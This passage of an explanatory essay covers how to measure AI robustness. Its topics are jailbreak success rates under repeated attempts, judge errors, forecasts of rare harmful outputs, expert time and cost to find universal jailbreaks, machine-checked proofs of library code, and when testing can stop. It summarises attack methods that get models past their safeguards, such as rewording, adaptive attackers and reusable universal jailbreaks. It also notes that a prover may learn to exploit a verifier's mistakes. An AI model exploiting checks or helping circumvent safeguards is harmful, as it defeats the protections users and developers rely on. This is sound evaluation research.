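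Biroli fitted the barrier model to data from two language models, using 300 answers to each of 100 random variations of each request, and then made 10,000 new attempts. The barrier model's predictions of the resisting share beyond the range of the original data were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. A Beta distribution fitted to the same range was off by a factor of 1.7 for one language model and 1.9 for the other.

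The exponential phase could result from using a short list of requests. On any finite list, one request has the lowest p. Once the attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average contains only that request's resistance, which falls exponentially. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential phase began later for larger subsets. If a strong attack had lowered the upper edge, adding requests would not keep delaying that phase. But Biroli used different attacks from Halder and colleagues, so this check shows that a short list can produce the pattern they found, not that it did so in their study. Repeating their strong attack on lists of increasing length would help settle the question.

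### Mistakes by the judge

Repeated attempts give the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful. After 10,000 attempts per request, the judge will have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of the requests.

Real judges can be much less accurate than that. Biroli ran two judges on the same answers. One flagged 4.4% as harmful and the other flagged 0.3%. When people reviewed a sample without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, changing the judge lowered one success rate after 1,000 attempts from 97.6% to 88.0%.

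The barrier model predicted the curves well with either judge, so a good fit doesn't show that a curve measures real harm. The 74% that Angell and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B may also include requests that produced only false alarms, because one false alarm in 10,000 answers is enough for a request to count.

### Forecasting rare failures across many users

A developer must also consider users who each ask only once. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The developer can usually test only hundreds or thousands of queries before release.

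In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict rare failures from a limited set of test queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when every sampled answer was harmless. They then extrapolate the highest of these probabilities to a larger number of queries, assuming that if p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, −log p falls as a power of n.

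Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 should have a probability of 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale instead of using two points.

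Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model generated 100,000 queries. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, and compared the forecasts with the measured values.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the data. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% accuracy figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled.

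To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can phrase the same information in many ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a revealing keyword. In that experiment, forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

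Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives any answer a judge considers harmful. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose a harmful answer has probability 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the copy. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 50 are harmful. Each is given a weight of 0.001 because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would turn up no harmful ones 95% of the time.

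In experiments, importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method uses an altered copy of the model, and building that copy requires the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model.

Angell and colleagues also had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past any safeguards. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of the 25 versions.

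They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%. If F is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most some level, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − F^n. For example, if F is 99.9%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds the level. The forecasts were reliable, but the test was fairly easy because the split was random, so almost every request had reworded versions in both groups.

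Both forecasting methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, whose future queries resemble their past ones. An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption by using the model's answers to choose the next query. In the Phi-4 example, an attacker who tried all 25 versions and kept the best would succeed about one time in five. A forecast based on the original wording would have underestimated that rate by a factor of about 200,000. Jones and colleagues state that their experiments cover only attackers who don't adapt. Evaluations of image classifiers overestimated robustness for the same reason, until researchers designed attacks for each defence.

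### Attackers with more skill or computing power

An attacker can put in more effort by making more attempts or by using a more capable model to devise the attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) examined more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. The attacking models imitated human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Attack success followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap. It was high when the attacker was more capable and dropped once the target was more capable.

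If the curve holds for human attackers too, people will become less effective at attacking models as the models improve. Human testing would then be less informative, but the models wouldn't necessarily be safe, since other attackers could use strong models of their own. Some targets lay far from the curve, and better attack methods shifted it, so the gap at which attacks stop working isn't a fixed property of the target. The paper also cites a finding by Howe and others that attackers gain more from extra computing power than defenders do.

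Davies (2025), however, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability was only weakly related to jailbreak resistance among the models tested by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to developers' effort and investment, for example in separate classifiers that scan conversations for harmful content.

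The two results are compatible because they compare different things. The capability curve shows what happens when the attacker changes along with the target, whereas Davies compares systems whose developers had invested very different amounts in protection. A more capable model may well be harder for a weak attacker to manipulate, but this doesn't mean its developer can leave out safeguards.

Attackers can also succeed more often by using more computation. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) measured four kinds of attack by the number of arithmetic operations they used. As that number increased, the attacks' success scores followed a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The curves depended strongly on the attacker's goal, and misinformation was typically easier to obtain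 than other kinds of harmful content. An average success rate over a mixed list of requests can therefore hide large differences between kinds of harm.

### Expert hours and attack costs

For deployed systems, the most direct measure of effort is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* uses this term for a general way around a model's safety rules, rather than one that works for a single request. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

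That large improvement applies only to certain kinds of request. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute's testers eventually broke every system they examined.

Search times like these are also uncertain. If experts find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate and a single search takes 7 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the average search time is about 2 to 280 hours. Several independent searches would narrow the interval considerably.

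Later tests found even larger differences between developers. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Withstanding such a test shows that jailbreaking a model with the methods tried costs more than the testers spent. A larger budget or a different method might still work.

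Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes success rates for single attempts, which are easier to compare across models. In November 2026, attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded on 5.7% of attempts against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. If attempts are independent, a single-attempt rate of 1.4% could mean a success rate anywhere from 1.4% to about 76% after 100 attempts. It would stay at 1.4% if 1.4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, and reach 76% if all requests are equally hard. To narrow the range, testers would have to publish results for repeated attempts on the same requests.

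The scaling curves also have to be read differently when a universal jailbreak exists, because the calculations so far treat each request as a separate problem. Once an attacker has a method that works on most requests, each further request takes very little effort. Seven hours of expert work may be strong protection for a single request, but it is much weaker protection if the attacker can reuse the result or share it with others.

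### What happens with unlimited attempts

Scaling curves are useful for estimating what an attacker can achieve with a known method and a limited number of attempts, but much less useful when the attacker has no limit on attempts.

One reason is that nobody can tell from the data whether a request is impossible or only very hard. When Biroli applied stricter standards of harm, all 10,000 attempts failed on up to 43 of the 400 requests. Suppose each attempt on those 43 had a one in ten million chance of success. The experiment would still have a 96% chance of recording no successes on them, but an attacker who made ten million attempts on each would succeed on about 63% of them.

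The predicted limit comes from the formula a researcher chooses. A Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that every request eventually succeeds, regardless of the data. A saturating exponential can level off below 100%, which seems to imply that some attacks will never work. If 10% of requests could never succeed, SABER could fit the early data well and still be wrong about the limit.

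If a language model samples its words at random and the developer doesn't exclude unlikely ones, every possible text has some probability, so endless sampling would eventually produce any harmful answer. That might take 10^100 attempts, though, which is more than any attacker could make. An output filter can reduce the probability of some answers to exactly zero, but showing that it blocks every harmful answer would require a definition of harm and a proof.

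The larger uncertainty is about methods that nobody has tried yet. Each curve describes one attack against one version of a model, so a new attack needs its own curve. In February 2026, two months after its trends report, UK AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Nobody could have predicted how well it would work from success rates measured with earlier attacks.

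## Open-source libraries: from random testing to proof

Ordinary software is easier to specify than a language model. Harmless advice is hard to define exactly, but a program that opens image files should never crash or write outside its memory, whatever the file contains. Engineers have tested open-source libraries for such failures for years, and in October 2026 researchers turned many of those tests into proofs.

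### How fuzzing works

A fuzzer starts with a few valid files, such as small images for an image decoder. It changes some bytes at random, runs the program on the changed file and records which parts of the code ran. If the file reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, so over millions of runs it gets deeper into the program. Engineers usually compile the program with extra checks that stop it at the first memory error, because many such errors wouldn't otherwise cause a crash.

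An engineer also has to write a fuzz test, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Each fuzz test is one entry point into the library's code.

Google's free OSS-Fuzz service has continuously fuzz-tested open-source projects since 2016. By May 2025, according to Google, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

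Some flaws survive all this testing. If a program takes a faulty branch only when four bytes have one particular value, a random change to those bytes has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Fuzzers can solve simple cases like this one, but not if the value depends on a long calculation. They also favour small files, which are faster to test, so a flaw that needs a 20 MB file can go unnoticed for years. The rule of three is little help in judging the remaining risk, because a fuzzer chooses each input based on earlier runs instead of drawing independently from a stated distribution.

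### From a test to a statement about every input

A fuzz test already contains most of a specification. It runs the library on one input after another and expects the program to exit normally each time. Replacing "each input tried" with "every input" gives a worst-case guarantee:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion

An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. The number of inputs of this length has more than 150 million digits, so nobody can try them all.

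A proof can cover them with a loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through a loop. Suppose a program reads a file of n bytes one byte at a time, using a counter i that starts at 0, and stops when i reaches n. The invariant is that i lies between 0 and n. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because the program adds 1 only when i is less than n. The program therefore never reads past the end of the file, whatever the file's contents or length.

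Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They are about the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct.

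The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). The two ratios understate the gap, because one line of C usually becomes several instructions and CompCert's proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes.

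No person has to read the proofs, because Rocq's kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes proofs an ideal task for language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model tries again.

Failed proofs were useful too, because a proof attempt exposes a bug when it needs a fact that the code doesn't guarantee. A proof for FFmpeg's H.264 decoder, for instance, would have failed because the code didn't prevent a real slice from getting the reserved number 65,535. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

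### Why undecidability was no obstacle

Program verification is undecidable in general. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a given program can crash. We could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, exits normally if the answer is "can crash", and crashes if the answer is "never crashes". The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no such checker exists. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Rice's theorem generalises that result.

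The argument rules out a checker that settles every program, but not a sound one that sometimes gives up. It also applies only to programs with unlimited memory. EconoTimes notes that the library proofs assume a fixed amount of memory, and with limited memory and input, someone with an enormous amount of time could run every case. The obstacle was the amount of computation required, as it is for formulas and neural networks.

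The proofs were feasible partly because people wrote these libraries to be correct. A programmer who reads the tenth entry of a list has usually checked first that the list has at least ten entries, and a proof can use that fact to show that the read is safe. Most such reasoning involves only a few nearby lines of code. By contrast, nobody designed the contradiction in an unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formula, and it is spread across a large part of the formula.

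The researchers could also change the program. A checker for arbitrary programs must take the code as it is, but Claude could repair code that blocked a proof. In FFmpeg, a line that rejects frames with more than 65,535 slices would supply the missing fact. Being able to change the code makes the task much easier than the one in the undecidability theorem, although the guarantee covers the repaired program, not the version people had already installed.

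Even with these advantages, Anthropic couldn't prove some entry points, and it released the specifications for those too. The figure of 239 counts only the successes, so it doesn't give a success rate.

The libraries are further evidence against the rule that guarantees are hardest to get for the systems that behave best. Years of fuzzing had already removed most of the failures that testing could find, but the proofs still succeeded. Careful programming probably explains both why the libraries behaved well and why the proofs succeeded.

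### What the proofs leave out

The proofs describe a single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. In a program with several threads, the threads can interfere with each other when they run at once, which OpenNET lists as a remaining risk. Another is dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code from the user's machine when it starts, so the code it runs may differ from the code in the proof. A third is faulty hardware, such as the flawed Pentium, on which a proof that assumes correct division would not have held.

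Most laptops and servers don't have RISC-V processors, and compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. Work on verifying programs for more common processors has begun. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs. Proofs about threaded code also seem possible, since researchers have proved properties of a small teaching operating system on a model with eight processor cores.

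The guarantee also depends on the software that checks the proof. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pass as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The library proofs use Rocq, so this bug doesn't affect them, but Rocq could have bugs of its own. In another case, kirancodes fuzzed a verified implementation of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified code that the program needs to run (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*).

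Most importantly, the proofs establish only the stated property. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would pass because it would never crash. An image decoder can satisfy the guarantee and still show every picture upside down. Likewise, after a repair is proved not to crash, someone still has to check separately that the code works correctly.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this type, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof based on a fuzz test covers only the kinds of failure that the test checks for. Proving more requires a fuller specification. zlib's format has a published standard, and OpenNET reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation conforms to it.

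Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, writing the specification and choosing the assumptions have become the bottleneck. Both work for a company that sells verification, but their point follows from the fact that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification under the chosen assumptions.

### Software without a specification

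Python has a reference manual but no exact specification. In practice, the language is defined by what CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, does. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026, a second AI agent had reviewed and passed 4,071 functions, about 16% of the program. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

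These theorems are about the Lean copies. The evidence that a copy matches the original comes from running both on tens of thousands of inputs. If 30,000 random inputs give no mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. So the case for the original program depends partly on behavioural evidence, however rigorous the proofs are.

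Anthropic's team met the same difficulty when Claude wrote a new interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. According to OpenNET, the team compared the interpreter with CPython itself by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 disagreements were all known edge cases.

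Correct behaviour is harder to define for a language model than for Python, because there is no reference program to compare it with. Image classifiers have a partial substitute in the perturbation ball, but it covers only small changes to labelled images. Learned models are also harder to prove correct than the libraries, because nobody chose their weights for reasons that could be written into a proof. They are harder to repair too, since retraining a network to remove one failure can change its answers on any input, whereas a new length check in a decoder affects only the files that fail it.

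Proofs can still cover the code a model writes and the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that decides which files it may open. Kleppmann would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

### Models that prove each answer

In the library work, Rocq checked each proof Claude wrote, so it didn't matter that Claude may have written many faulty ones along the way or that nobody had proved anything about Claude itself. Amit and colleagues apply this idea to a model's answers in general. They propose that models prove each answer to a sound verifier, and they call such models Self-Proving.

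Suppose, for example, that a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is right. Any common divisor of 462 and 1,071 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 21, so no common divisor exceeds 21. A model that answered 7 could not find such an equation for 7, because adding or subtracting multiples of 462 and 1,071 always gives a multiple of 21.

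If the model succeeds on 90% of inputs, users get a proved answer for those inputs and know that they have no accepted answer for the rest. The zero-error algorithms described earlier behave the same way. Users get this behaviour without anyone having to inspect the model's weights.

Amit and colleagues analyse two ways to train such a model. In Transcript Learning, the model imitates records of conversations that ended with the verifier accepting. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model interacts with the verifier and learns from the attempts that succeed. This second method needs no records, but a model that never convinces the verifier has no successes to learn from.

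A proof can be an exchange between a prover and a verifier instead of a single message, which makes more claims provable. An unsatisfiable formula may have no short certificate, but a prover can still convince a verifier that it is unsatisfiable by using a protocol by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

1. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and turn each clause into an expression that equals 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if not. "A or B or not C" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c. The product of all 600 expressions is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so its sum over all 2^100 assignments counts the satisfying ones. The prover claims that this sum is 0. All arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2^100, so a positive count can't turn into 0.
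2. The verifier asks for the same sum with the first variable left open. The answer is a short polynomial g in one variable, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, fixes the first variable at r, and asks the prover to justify the value g(r) in the same way, with the second variable left open.
4. After 100 rounds every variable has a value. The verifier evaluates the product at that point and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

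A prover with a false claim has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. A wrong polynomial of degree d agrees with the right one for at most d choices of r, so the error almost certainly carries over from round to round until the verifier's final calculation detects it. The degrees add up to at most 1,800 because each literal in the formula contributes at most one, so a false claim survives with probability below 1 in 10^26.

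In 1992, Adi Shamir extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory (*State of the Art Report* on verified computation, 2023). But these protocols make only the checking easy. In the example, an honest prover who computes the sums directly has to add 2^100 terms. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies doubly-efficient proofs, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input. A trained model could realistically act as the prover only if the prover's workload were similarly modest.

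Self-Proving models therefore suit tasks where a correct answer has an exact definition, someone can write a sound verifier for it, and a model can find the proofs. Arithmetic, formal mathematics and code with a specification qualify. So do optimisation problems with good certificates, such as linear programs. The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick problem does not, because a model could find a nearly optimal solution but there is no known efficient way to prove that it is nearly optimal. Persuasiveness in an essay and kindness in medical advice have no exact definition. A correct answer can also be unsafe, since a verifier for chemical syntheses would accept a correct recipe for a nerve agent.

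The hard part is supplying the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that Self-Proving models rely on hand-designed verifiers, and examines trained ones. A trained verifier can handle questions for which nobody can write exact rules, but it can also make mistakes, and a prover trained against it may learn to exploit them. Human verifiers have the same weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, which a tired reader of a long argument doesn't do.

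## When to stop testing: aircraft software, driverless cars and language models

Most software has no proof of correctness, so someone has to decide when it has been tested enough to release. Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before language models existed, and they found that testing could not come close to demonstrating the reliability they wanted.

### A billion hours without a failure

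A common target for life-critical aircraft systems is at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that target takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day would need 82 years to log those hours, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation in the early 1990s for a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once every 10 billion hours on average, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

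Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by working out how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate λ seems equally likely. The chance of t hours without failure is e^(−λt), and the chance of 2t hours without failure is e^(−2λt). Integrating these over all values of λ gives 1/t and 1/(2t). Their ratio, one half, is the chance that a system that has run for t hours without failure will run for another t. A year without failure therefore justifies 50% confidence in a second such year and very little confidence in the next thousand years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim on scientific grounds relatively modest.

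Engineers might hope to extrapolate from the bugs they have already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of debugging. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these numbers and extended it. A flight computer that takes ten inputs a second can meet the target only if it fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 10^15. On the fitted line the program gets there after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone takes about 340,000 years of running. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

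Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. In an experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Testers also can't establish independence at the level they need. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

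Testing is practical for systems that make few decisions, if each decision is quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that takes one input a day would take only about 1.3 years at ten inputs a second. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second in normal use, so testing them at that rate saves no time. Aviation authorities therefore examine how engineers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the software, instead of demanding a measured failure rate.

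### 271 million miles

Matching human drivers is a much lower standard than the aircraft target. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died in crashes for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

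That assumes perfect cars. If the cars kill people about as often as human drivers do, measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that they cite neither of the aerospace papers that had made a similar argument long before.

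Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, has since driven almost the whole distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers on comparable roads would have had about 58. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 180 and 1,020. Three is a small count, but even at the upper end of its 95% confidence interval, about 8.8, the reduction in serious crashes would be 85%.

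These data are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, so even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars do no worse. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, which are frequent enough to compare. It also warns against using a national average, and adjusts its human benchmark to the areas where its cars drive. That benchmark leaves out freeways, and the cities have little or no snow. The software also changed over those miles, so the record covers a series of versions rather than the current one alone.

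Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers. The company describes the crash data as a check after the fact, and says it decides before release whether a version is safe enough. It does this through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo's cars were therefore already on the road when they accumulated the mileage that Kalra and Paddock asked for, so the company had to justify putting them there on other grounds.

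### Starting with what engineers already know

The rule of three assumes that nobody knew anything about a car before its first mile. Researchers at City, University of London revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem without that assumption. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of them explains that engineers would take many precautions before building such a vehicle, so the researchers asked how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

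A Bayesian calculation requires a full prior distribution over possible failure rates, which engineers can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the final claim.

Call the stated confidence θ, the low rate ε and the rate to be ruled out p. Clean miles are the least likely for a good car if its rate is exactly ε, the highest value the statement allows. They are the most likely for a bad car if its rate is just above p. The worst prior therefore puts probability θ at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

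θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−np))

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For the human death rate, with ε a tenth of p, the results are as follows.

| Confidence before driving | Clean miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | none |

A justified prior of 90% cuts the required driving by almost three quarters. A weak prior doesn't help, and at 50% the requirement is higher than the 275 million miles from the rule of three. The two methods are used to answer different questions, since the rule of three doesn't give a probability that this car is safe.

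These savings depend on a justified prior. If engineers state 90% when their evidence supports only 50%, 76 million clean miles justify 68% confidence, not 95%. Even with a justified prior, testing takes too long for aircraft software. If engineers start with 90% confidence that the failure rate is a tenth of the target, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours still takes 830 million clean hours, or about 95,000 years. Almost all the confidence in such a system has to come from how engineers built it and from analysis of its design.

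### What clean tests leave open in a language model

Language models are quicker to test than cars because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. They also handle far more requests. The table is for a hypothetical service that receives 100 million requests a day and is checked with random tests that resemble those requests.

| Tests without a failure | 95% bound on failure probability | Failures a day still possible |
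|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

If none fail, the first thousand tests rule out failure rates above 0.3%. The next 9,000 only lower that bound to 0.03%, and each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many tests as the last. The service handles 10,000 requests, as many as all these tests combined, in less than nine seconds.

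These best-case figures assume that the model treats tests and real requests alike, that someone notices every failure, and that nobody chooses requests to cause failures. A developer also can't use the table alone to decide when to stop testing, because 30,000 failures a day could be trivial or intolerable depending on the kind of failure.

### The value of another test

Decision theorists judge a test by whether it could change what someone does. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. This value is zero if every possible result leads to the same decision. Testers should stop when no result they could feasibly get would change the decision, or when the expected improvement is worth less than the test costs.

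Suppose each answer from a model is worth one cent and each failure costs $50. Releasing the model pays off if its failure probability is below 0.01/50, or 0.02%. Suppose also that all failure probabilities seem equally likely before testing. After n tests with k failures, the expected failure probability is then (k + 1)/(n + 2).

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the estimated failure rate is about 0.1%, so the developer should hold the model back. Another 10,000 tests could change that decision. The estimate would fall to 0.009% if they showed no failures and to 0.018% if they showed one, and either rate is low enough for release. The chance of at most one failure is 17%. If the gain from each result is weighted by its probability, the tests are worth about $57,000 for each day the service would run, far more than they are likely to cost.

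After 100,000 tests without a failure, the expected failure probability is 0.001%, and the developer should release the system. Another 10,000 tests would be practically worthless, because they would reverse the decision only if at least 22 of them failed, and the developer expects about 0.1 failures.

If each failure instead costs $10 million, the break-even probability falls to one in a billion, and reaching it takes about a billion clean tests. A developer who can run only a million tests will hold the model back whatever the results, so these tests don't affect the decision either, even though the harm is far greater. If the developer stops testing here, it must keep the model off the market or find another kind of evidence.

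People miss out on a product's benefits while they wait for testing to finish. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. But releasing the cars on this basis requires knowing that they are 10% safer, and by Kalra and Paddock's method, showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 22 billion miles of driving. The scenario gives a good reason to release cars before they are perfect, but a weaker reason to release them before anyone has measured their safety.

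### Stopping early without cheating

A tester who checks results during testing and stops when they look good can be badly misled. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. If the tester starts again after each failed run and reports only the clean one, the chance of getting a clean run within ten attempts is 40%.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let testers check the results after every input while still controlling the risk of a wrong conclusion. The tester fixes two failure probabilities in advance, say 0.01% for an acceptable model and 0.1% for an unacceptable one, and after each input updates the ratio of how likely the results so far are under each.

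1. The ratio of unacceptable to acceptable starts at 1.
2. Each failure multiplies it by 10, because failures are ten times as likely in the unacceptable model.
3. Each clean test multiplies it by about 0.9991.
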